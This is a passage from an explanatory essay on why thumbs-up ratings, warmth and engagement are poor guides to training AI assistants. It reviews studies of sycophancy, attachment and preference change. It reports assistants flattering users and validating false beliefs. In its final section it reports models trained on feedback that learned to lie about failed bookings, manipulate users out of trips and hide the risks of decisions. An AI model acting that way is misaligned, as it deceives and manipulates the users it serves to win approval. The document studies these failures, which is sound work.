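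The obvious explanation is that people enjoy hearing they behaved well. The social psychologist Anat Perry says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that an assistant's subtle flattery "makes us feel good". Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people value a good opinion of themselves for its own sake, much as they value other pleasures.

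But a user with no vanity could also rate agreement highly. Suppose she is 80% sure she was in the right and thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. A good adviser reaches the correct verdict 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. She should expect a good adviser to agree with her in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases and a poor one in 50%. If this adviser agrees, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 74/124, or 60%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 26/76, or 34%. She has reasoned correctly from her beliefs, but if she was in the wrong, she will usually give a good adviser a lower rating.

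Her reasoning fails when an adviser agrees with everybody, because she can then learn nothing from its agreement. Participants didn't seem to suspect that the assistant was doing this. They often described the agreeable assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the second experiment agreement had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective.

Learning that the assistant takes everyone's side might change a user's rating if she had mistaken agreement for accuracy, but might not if she simply enjoys the praise. Even if her rating changed, the advice could still influence her. In the second experiment, people who believed that a reply came from an AI rated it lower than people who believed that a human had written the same words, but the reply influenced both groups equally. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared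 three kinds of label with no label, and its title gives a similar result.

### Ratings of conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how people rate agreement when they bring their own problems to an assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. (This is a different Sharma from the one who interviewed people about giving feedback.) Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, worked at Anthropic.

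The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. All three could happen to the woman writing to her estranged friend. If Claude confidently told her that the friend was a narcissist, it might distort her beliefs. If it told her that self-respect should come before friendship, it might replace her own value judgement. And if it wrote a letter that she sent unchanged, her action might not express what she cares about. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each of the three. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of theirs.

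Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. Beliefs were most often distorted through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright invention. Users usually sought the validation themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?"

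Among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions had above-average thumbs-up rates. The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Thumbs-up rates were well below average when users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or taken an action that didn't reflect their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief.

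The contrast suggests that ratings reflect harm only once the user has noticed it. People who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote comments like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". They had seen how the other person reacted, or felt that the words weren't theirs. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy against them wrote that Claude had opened their eyes. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most of those people still believed in the conspiracy. Someone who thinks she has uncovered a plot may see a quarrel with her family as further proof, so waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating wouldn't help.

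Part of the contrast, however, comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised actions that went against someone's values mainly when the person expressed regret, and people who express regret tend to press thumbs-down. They recognised adopted beliefs when people said they had adopted them, often gratefully. The result therefore doesn't show that most people who act on Claude's advice come to regret it. Someone who sent a disastrous letter and never returned to the conversation wouldn't be counted among the regretful users, and any thumbs-up she had given would still count in Claude's favour.

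### Other explanations for the high ratings

Each rating in this analysis covered a whole conversation. A user might press thumbs-up after forty messages because Claude fixed her CV in the last three, even if it had flattered her in the rest. Users also saw no alternative answers, so more careful replies might have earned even higher ratings. The researchers claim only that the ratings should have been lower if users had noticed this kind of behaviour and disliked it.

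The subject of a conversation could also affect its rating. People often press thumbs-down when code doesn't run, which would lower the average rating and make conversations about relationships look popular by comparison. Sharma and colleagues considered this and found similar patterns across all subject areas, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also consider the possibility that many people have a lasting wish to let someone else decide, in which case a high rating might match what users would say on reflection. Their own examples make this plausible. In one invented conversation, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten all day, can't think straight and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer orders the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows the situation best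 and asks what sounds more doable. The researchers' automatic grader classed the first answer as disempowering, but many people in that state would prefer that answer and would probably still be glad of it the next day.

Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. People can defer to a doctor and remain in charge of their lives, as long as the doctor acts on what they care about. A thumbs-up can't show whether a user wanted this sort of help or was too upset to want anything else. For the users who wrote "it wasn't me", the wish to hand over a decision didn't last, but there are too few of them to say how common that is.

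### Testing a preference model

If users reward these conversations, a preference model might learn to reward them too. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They started with 3,600 invented conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, such as a firm moral verdict on the user's partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which scores N replies with the preference model and selects the one with the highest score. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result.

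Suppose half of Claude's replies are disempowering, and a preference model picks the best of N replies, with N = 4. If the model always ranks disempowering replies lowest, it picks one only when all four are disempowering, which happens 6% of the time. If it always ranks them highest, it picks one 94% of the time. If its rankings are unrelated to disempowerment, it picks one half the time for any N.

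Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Selecting for higher scores did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The model did favor one reply over another in individual cases. For example, it scored the order to eat at 0.84 and the gentler version at −0.14. If the scores work as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the order would have a 73% chance of being chosen over the gentler version. Over the whole set, such differences roughly cancelled out.

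That is more reassuring than the thumbs data, which suggest that a model trained on raw ratings alone would favour these replies. Also training a preference model for honesty and harmlessness may offset users' preference for them. The OpenAI episode fits this reading, since the trouble apparently began when thumbs ratings gained influence at the expense of other signals. Still, a preference model that neither rewards nor penalises these replies does not reduce them.

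The test is limited by its artificial, deliberately difficult conversations and its noisy grader. The grader sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason, or accepted the same advice only when the assistant added "but you know best". Random errors like these would hide part of any real preference, so the preference model may be less neutral than it looks.

### What a thumbs-down shows

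OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". A thumbs-down is most reliable when users can see the fault themselves, such as when code doesn't run or the assistant ignores an instruction. The low ratings from Claude's regretful users are informative for the same reason, since those users had learned something about the advice after asking for it.

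A thumbs-down on personal advice is harder to interpret. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave lower ratings to replies that told them what disinterested outsiders thought, and in ordinary use some of those replies would presumably get a thumbs-down. Training an assistant to avoid every reply that gets one would teach it to withhold unwelcome opinions. It would be safer for the developer to read the conversation first and check whether the user had pointed out a mistake or only disliked the opinion.

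A lack of thumbs-downs is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Sharma and colleagues note that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so conversations that could distort someone's judgement may make up a growing share of those that people rate. An assistant's approval rate could then rise every year because the code it writes works more often, even if its advice about estranged friends gets no better.

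## What people who seek emotional support like, want and gain

A widow may rate an assistant highly in her first week of using it and less highly in the fifth, yet still talk to it every night. A developer who trains on her early ratings assumes that she will keep valuing the same things. Researchers have tested this assumption by following several thousand people for weeks after their first conversation.

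### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. People normally want what they like, as when they return to a restaurant because they enjoyed the food. But someone may check her phone dozens of times a day, enjoy hardly any of it, and still feel uneasy when she leaves the phone at home. In gambling and drug addiction, people pursue something they enjoy less and less, even when it ruins them. In milder cases, the habit mostly takes time from sleep, exercise or friends.

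A rating given after a conversation mainly measures liking, while a return visit comes closer to measuring wanting. Suppose the widow's rating falls from 80 out of 100 in the first week to 65 in the fifth, while the number of evenings a week when she would hate to miss the conversation rises from two to six. A developer who looked only at ratings would think she was losing interest, and one who looked only at her more frequent return visits would think the assistant suited her better every week, but neither could tell whether she was any less lonely.

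Wanting resembles what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, but in their model, using a platform never changes the user. If wanting grows with use, how much the widow wants a conversation in the fifth week depends partly on her conversations in the first four.

### An assistant with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to an assistant regularly. They recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK population in age, gender and race, and had them talk to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024.

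A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers that made the model's replies warmer when they added it to these lists and colder when they subtracted it. A multiplier, λ, set the strength. At λ = 1 the replies were full of humour, professed emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the relationship. At λ = −1 they were formal and distant, and at λ = 0 the model behaved as usual. The trial also included λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5.

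Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to depart from them. In a simulated test, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, and the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

Participants talked with an AI assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a subject (personal and emotional topics or debates about UK policy), the assistant's level of warmth, and whether it remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the assistant was from 0 to 100. Every Friday they also answered questions about their attachment to it. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

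### How the appeal of warmth changed

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking assistants (those with λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points.

People losing interest in the warm assistants explains only part of this change. Engagingness fell by 0.17 points per session for relationship-seeking assistants and rose by 0.19 for relationship-avoiding ones, or about 3.2 and 3.6 points over the 19 sessions after the first. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people coming to like an assistant that had seemed dull at first, which an A/B test lasting a day or two would have missed.

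Relationship-seeking assistants, however, scored only 0.22 points higher on helpfulness over the month than relationship-avoiding ones, a difference well within the margin of error, and the gap didn't change significantly with time. Participants evidently could enjoy an assistant's manner without thinking it made the assistant more useful, but a single thumbs-up doesn't separate the two judgements.

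Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those used in training systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their data support this in that the preference weakened over time, but it did not reverse. Participants still found the warmer assistants more engaging after four weeks. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the remaining gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

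Conversations about emotional topics also lost some of their early appeal. In the first session, people who discussed their own lives found the assistant 2.6 points more engaging and 3.9 points more likeable than people who debated policy did. Averaged over the month, they found it hardly more engaging and 4.3 points less helpful. Yet they relied on it more, and the difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The reliance score combined how much people wished they could discuss problems with the assistant between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice.

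### Why moderate warmth scored best

Participants preferred a moderate amount of warmth. The assistant at λ = 0.5 was the most engaging, produced the most attachment and left people most interested in having an AI companion in future. All three measures were lower at λ = 1.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human. Many users enjoy a friendly tone but may be put off when software claims to have had a childhood or displays strong emotion. The researchers had checked a simpler explanation, that strong steering garbled the text. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the replies remained coherent across the range of settings they later used.

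As warmth increased, the model's rate of sycophantic answers on a standard test also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of what participants liked about the warmer assistants may have been agreement. But sycophancy kept rising with λ while approval peaked at 0.5, so agreement can't explain why the warmest assistant did worse than the moderately warm one.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. We would expect this rise if companies had been training on reactions to brief conversations, when warmth has its greatest advantage. Companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose, and we can't tell from the trend which explanation is right.

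### Attachment and its limits

Each Friday, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. It was 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking assistants. It rose over the month for everyone, somewhat faster with those assistants.

Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant, so it may reflect an ordinary dislike of endings as well as a growing drive. Viewers can be sad when a television series ends even if the last season was poor, and most don't look for another series exactly like it.

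However, participants who had used relationship-seeking assistants rated their chances of seeking AI companionship in future almost 6 points higher than those who had used relationship-avoiding ones, after adjusting for their initial answers. A single session had no significant effect on this rating a month later.

The researchers also tested whether participants would give up time for the assistant. At the end of the study, people could leave at once or stay longer to say goodbye to it, and 44% chose to say goodbye. They reported more separation distress than those who left at once (66 points versus 36). But overall, the share who said goodbye did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding assistants, so the evidence that warmth increases wanting comes mainly from self-reports.

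Declining excitement and growing attachment needn't be a bad sign, since long marriages often follow the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues reply that a good human relationship also deepens, whereas their participants felt less connected to the assistant and less understood by it as the weeks passed, especially with the warmer versions. The participants' sadness at losing the assistant still grew.

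Averages can hide very different people, so the researchers sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Liking and wanting rose or fell together in most people, but a worrying 23% wanted the assistant more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that this group includes roughly 25% of people who use a relationship-seeking assistant and 21% of those who use a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of one additional person for every 23 users. The difference was one for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm assistant to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

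About a fifth of people showed this pattern even with assistants designed to be distant, though in some of them the changes may have been too small to matter. Warmth increased the risk, but most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have done so without it.

### Four weeks without a measurable benefit

This would not be much of a concern if the conversations were improving people's lives. Participants completed established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into a score for emotional health and another for social health.

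Relationship-seeking assistants made no discernible difference to either. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, or half a point in either direction on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points. A worthwhile average benefit from warmth over the trial's four weeks is therefore unlikely. Warm assistants did improve people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this effect shrank as the sessions went on.

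After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group was slightly better off and the emotional group was no different. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial. They didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so the comparison between the emotional and policy groups is weaker than the others.

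These participants were ordinary adults paid to talk to an assistant. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. The widow talks to her assistant because she finds the evenings unbearable, and an average over people who don't have that problem doesn't show how the assistant affects her.

### Following advice without feeling better

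Someone who seeks support may also want advice, which could help even if the conversation itself doesn't. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a trial with 2,302 UK adults. Both this trial and the one on warmth come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and some researchers worked on both.

Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about their hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. More than 60% did so even when the advice had serious or hard-to-reverse consequences.

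But 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice, since GPT-4o gives tips about hobbies too. Nobody checked what people had done, and some may have said yes because they thought it was the expected answer. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is therefore a better measure than the 75% figure of how much more often people follow advice when it is personal.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group on the study's combined well-being scale, as might be expected after 20 minutes of thinking about what was wrong. By the follow-up a few weeks later, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 and could easily have been due to chance. A developer who judged the conversations by how people felt at the end would have preferred the ones about hobbies, but would have had no reason to prefer either kind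 based on the follow-up.

Hindsight ratings would have been misleading in a different way. At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. In the control group, people who had followed tips about their hobbies reported the same one-point advantage. Without that comparison, the ratings would have looked like good evidence that advice on personal problems works. Perhaps following almost any suggestion makes people feel better, or perhaps people who feel able to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to be doing well.

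The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. Someone who finally books a blood test or rewrites a CV may be better off in ways that a well-being questionnaire won't detect for months. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. Each person had just one conversation, with a filter that blocked the few potentially harmful replies, so the trial provides little evidence about people who ask for advice every night.

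Giving GPT-4o access to participants' personal details helped slightly. It raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and made well-being at the follow-up 0.05 higher than without those details. But people who got the personalised advice ended up no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies.

### Loneliness and heavy use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT regularly for four weeks. They randomly varied how people used it, including whether they typed or spoke, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

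An early analysis of the trial linked voice conversations to better well-being, after controlling for the time people spent on them. In the October 2025 revision of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the conditions they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes.

Heavy use may not be what makes people lonely, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use and lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study in *Psychological Science*, tried to separate these explanations by following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social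 connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict how connected they felt.

The widow's usage and loneliness would rise together whether using the assistant made her lonelier or a lonely month led her to use it more. In the second case, the conversations might even be keeping her loneliness from getting worse.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. An average over all users therefore mostly describes people who use the assistant for other things, and their thumbs-up ratings would far outnumber those of the few who depend on it for comfort.

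### A purpose-built app

Some studies do find benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish with 486 students at three American colleges. The app asks how the user is feeling, offers a short conversation with a chatbot named Sunnie, and then suggests an activity such as breathing exercises, writing down three good things, or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked half the students to use it at least twice a week for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list.

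By the end of the trial, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their sense of belonging and resilience also improved more. Loneliness fell in both groups, as it often does once a term gets going, but it fell slightly faster among students with the app. The trial found no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

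The results need some caution. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares. Most of the significant effects were only just significant, with p-values between .02 and .05. If the outcomes were unrelated, chance alone would be unlikely to produce so many of these effects, but a student who feels better in general will probably report more belonging, more resilience and less loneliness. Knowing that they had received a well-being app while others were waiting for one could have made students feel better in general.

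In *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (2025), Hedrih describes a study of severely lonely students in China who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot. After one, three and five months, their loneliness had fallen more than that of the comparison students.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
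| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Colder version of the same assistant | Four weeks | No discernible benefit from warmth |
| Luettgau and colleagues | UK adults | Chat about hobbies | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Lower well-being at first, then no difference |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT trial participants | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Four weeks | No significant effect of assigned use |
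| Cachia and colleagues | US students | Waiting list | Six weeks | Small gains, including in loneliness |

The comparison group probably explains much of the difference in results. Suppose that any friendly activity a few times a week raises well-being by 2 points, and that talking about feelings adds nothing to this. A trial that compares emotional conversations with a waiting list will find a benefit of 2 points, while one that compares them with chats about hobbies will find none, and both will be correct. For the widow, the right comparison is with what she would otherwise do in the evening. If she would sit alone doing nothing, the waiting-list trial is more relevant. If she would eventually have phoned her sister, neither trial includes the right alternative.

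An app's purpose could also matter. Flourish directs its users to real-world activities, often with other people, and students spent only about 5 to 20 minutes a week on the app. The participants who tested warm and cold assistants talked to them for 25 to 50 minutes a week, and nothing in the design encouraged them to see anyone. Cachia and colleagues suspect that Flourish's activities contributed to the fall in loneliness, but they can't show this because they didn't compare the full app with the chatbot alone.

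People who are severely lonely also have more room to improve than adults in general. A chatbot might help someone who has nobody to talk to but not someone with a full social life. But the Flourish trial found no significant evidence that its effects depended on students' initial mental health.

Length of use is a weaker explanation. If chatbots helped only while they were new, the longer trials should have found smaller benefits. Instead, the six-week trial found gains where the four-week trials didn't, and the Chinese students were still less lonely after five months. But differences in design could easily hide an effect of duration, and no trial has yet compared the same assistant with the same alternative over both a month and a year.

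### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, daily users protested. They had kept using it for months after its less validating successor, GPT-5, became available. It is unclear whether they preferred GPT-4o on reflection or still wanted it after it had stopped helping them.

The trial with warm and cold assistants gives some reason to suspect that users' distress over GPT-4o reflected attachment rather than benefit. Warmth increased attachment in the trial without improving anyone's well-being, and many of GPT-4o's users were attached to its warmth. Their distress would then be the same reaction that the trial measured on its last Friday, but after much longer use. Their protests don't show that they benefited, since people also fight to keep habits that do them no good.

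But distress at losing something is poor evidence that the attachment is unhealthy. People also grieve when a favourite café closes or a good doctor retires. In the same trial, 68.2% of participants came to want the assistant more, and about two thirds of them (45.2% of all participants) also came to like it more. If the protesters resembled those participants, most would have been defending something they still enjoyed. But they may have been different, since they were a tiny group who had chosen to stay with one model.

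The people who preferred GPT-4o also had better grounds for their preference than someone who presses thumbs-up after one answer. They had used it for a long time, could have switched, and said they stayed because GPT-5 seemed cold. Those who publicly defend their attachment also seem to endorse it, unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wishes he didn't want the drug. In that sense their preference was reflective, but it could still rest on a mistake. Someone who values GPT-4o because she feels it always understands her might feel differently if she learned how readily it agreed with everyone.

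People who are not among the most attached to an assistant can also react strongly when it changes. Phang and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in November 2024. Both heavy users of its voice mode and randomly chosen voice users appeared sensitive to changes in its voice or personality. The heavy users reported only slightly more distress, and only a minority of each group thought of ChatGPT as a friend. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about the product may have been more likely to answer.

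Researchers could have gathered better evidence by asking GPT-4o's daily users, before the model was retired, how much they still enjoyed the conversations and whether they were glad that they wanted them. A user who said she no longer enjoyed the conversations but couldn't get through an evening without them would fit the pattern of wanting without liking. The pattern would not fit a user who still enjoyed them, slept well and saw her friends.

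If GPT-4o's former users were asked again six months later, their answers would be harder to interpret. Participants in the trial gradually warmed to assistants that had seemed cold at first, and these users may have done the same with GPT-4o's successors. If so, their contentment would show that they had adapted to the loss, but not that they had been wrong to object to it.

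## When the assistant changes what the user prefers

Suppose the woman with the estranged friend likes an accusing draft because the assistant has taught her that friends should settle their grievances before they make up. Her rating can be sincere and still be poor evidence of whether the advice is good. For example, suppose half of all advice is good, and users approve of 90% of good advice and 30% of bad advice. Advice they approve of then has a 75% chance of being good (45 of every 60 approved pieces). If the assistant persuades users to approve of 90% of the bad advice too, approved advice has only a 50% chance of being good, the same as advice in general. But overall approval rises from 60% to 90%, which looks like an improvement to the developer.

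### Information, mood, taste and value

An assistant can change what the woman prefers just by telling her something true. Suppose it uses dates she has mentioned to point out that her friend moved house in the month when two of her letters went unanswered. She drops the accusing draft, though she still cares about the same things. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) draws a similar distinction between preferences and values. Someone may want a restaurant that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy reflects a value. The woman's later rating deserves more weight than her earlier one if the friend really did move, but if the assistant invented the move, her approval is no evidence that the advice was good.

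If an assistant temporarily changes a user's mood, only the ratings she gives while the mood lasts become unreliable evidence of her longer-run preferences. After an hour of going over old quarrels, she may want to send a letter that she would tear up the next morning. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a language model as a thinking partner. The model didn't name any values or argue for a side, but participants' priorities shifted towards personal concerns. The shift was about as large as in experiments that set out to change people's values, and it had receded by the next task. A developer who asks for a rating straight after a conversation would be measuring preferences when such a shift is strongest.

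Changes in taste can also last longer. After months of reading the assistant's drafts, the woman may prefer its brisk paragraphs to the rambling letters she used to write. Neither preference is a mistake. Her later ratings are a good guide to what she will like next, but they don't show that the assistant gave her what she originally wanted.

A change of taste is more worrying when it makes the user easier to satisfy at her own expense. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied.

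The belief that friends should settle their grievances first is a value, since it concerns what friendship requires. Assistants can apparently change values too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a persuasive chatbot pushed some participants towards stricter moral judgements and others towards more lenient ones. Their ratings of how immoral an act was and how much punishment it deserved shifted in the direction the chatbot pushed, and the shift was still there 14 days later. Because the direction depended on the chatbot, a participant's adopting a view was little evidence for it, although some participants may have heard a good argument. When an assistant changes a user's values, the user's later ratings are less reliable the more easily the assistant could have produced the opposite change.

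People also change their values on purpose. Someone may take up an art form to appreciate it better, and the woman might ask the assistant to help her become more forgiving. If she later judges its drafts by a more forgiving standard, that is the change she asked for. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes from manipulation and point out that people have preferences about how their own preferences change.

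It is hard to tell from a conversation which kind of change has happened. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues told their automatic grader not to count "genuine moral learning" as distortion, meaning cases in which a user had thought about Claude's view and felt that it truly represented her values. The rule is sensible, but people whom an assistant has successfully manipulated will often feel the same way.

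An assistant may also get higher ratings by persuading users to agree with it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants with particular opinions and found the ones that shared their own opinions more trustworthy and more competent. The experiment didn't test whether this also holds for opinions a user picked up from the assistant. If it does, persuading a user would raise the assistant's later ratings on every subject.

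### Which preferences should count

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each action a system takes, and developers usually assume that the function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how she judges an action, including her beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the scores she would give in that state. The system's actions can change θ, so the best behaviour depends on whether the developer adds up the scores the user would give in her initial state, in the state she ends up in, or in her state at each moment.

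Suppose the assistant helps the woman for two months and can do so in three ways. It can help her write friendly notes, which leaves her standards alone. It can suggest that she raise one grievance as well, and she comes to value plain speaking a little more. Or it can urge her to settle everything first, and by the second month she agrees that she should. The numbers are invented:

| Kind of help | Monthly value by her original standard | Monthly value by her second-month standard | Total by the original standard | Total by the later standard | Total by the standard of each month |
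|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly notes | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One grievance | 5 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Settle everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The assistant should help with friendly notes if we judge by her original standard, but urge her to settle everything if we judge by the one she ends up with. If we score each month by the standard she holds at the time, raising one grievance has the highest total, 5 + 8 = 13. That total also assumes that a point means the same in both months, which philosophers and economists dispute.

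If the assistant is judged by the user's original preferences, it can't raise its score just by changing the user's mind. But this standard also holds people to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

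Judging suggestions by the user's later preferences takes account of what she has learned, but it also gives the assistant an incentive to influence her, because her earlier preferences no longer count. The same difficulty arises with transformative experiences such as having a child, but the assistant, unlike the child, has been trained to win approval.

When recommendation systems add up clicks or viewing time, they are roughly scoring each moment by the user's current standard. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences". In a live test, training on them raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with a reward model. Using feedback directly avoids the errors of a model that predicts it. But if the recommendations have changed what viewers like, the feedback reflects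 their changed tastes, and longer watch time won't show that the change occurred.

A developer could instead use the standard the woman would have reached without the assistant. On her own, she might have decided by the second month that she owed her friend an apology. The assistant can't influence this standard, but nobody can observe it, and a developer who used it would give an assistant no credit for helping people become better than they would have been alone.

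Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the user it could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as with no action. In several of their examples, the system therefore does nothing.

They also doubt that a cleverer formula would help. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. In another, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. The two examples have exactly the same numbers. Many people would side with Bob's original preference and Diana's later one, but no formula based on the numbers alone can do both.

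The developer can solve part of this puzzle by separating beliefs from values. Unlike Diana, the converted Bob believes things that are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a change of belief alone perhaps shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, and they mention scoring everything by what the person would want if their beliefs were correct. That would resolve Bob's case if the developer knows which beliefs are correct. It wouldn't resolve the woman's case if the assistant has told her nothing false, because no fact settles whether friends should air their grievances first.

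### Training on simulated users

Even if an assistant could score well by influencing users, training might not lead it to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it would, using small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and provided the feedback. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the assistant on those with especially good or bad feedback.

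The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. In all four settings, the assistant learned harmful ways to please the simulated users within a few rounds. It encouraged destructive habits in users who wanted support for them. When the booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather. A user who no longer wanted the trip would have less reason to complain about the failed booking.

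When users were unsure about doing something risky, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead. They then gave better ratings, but only because Williams and colleagues had arranged for them to have a good experience. The researchers admit that this set-up was unrealistic.

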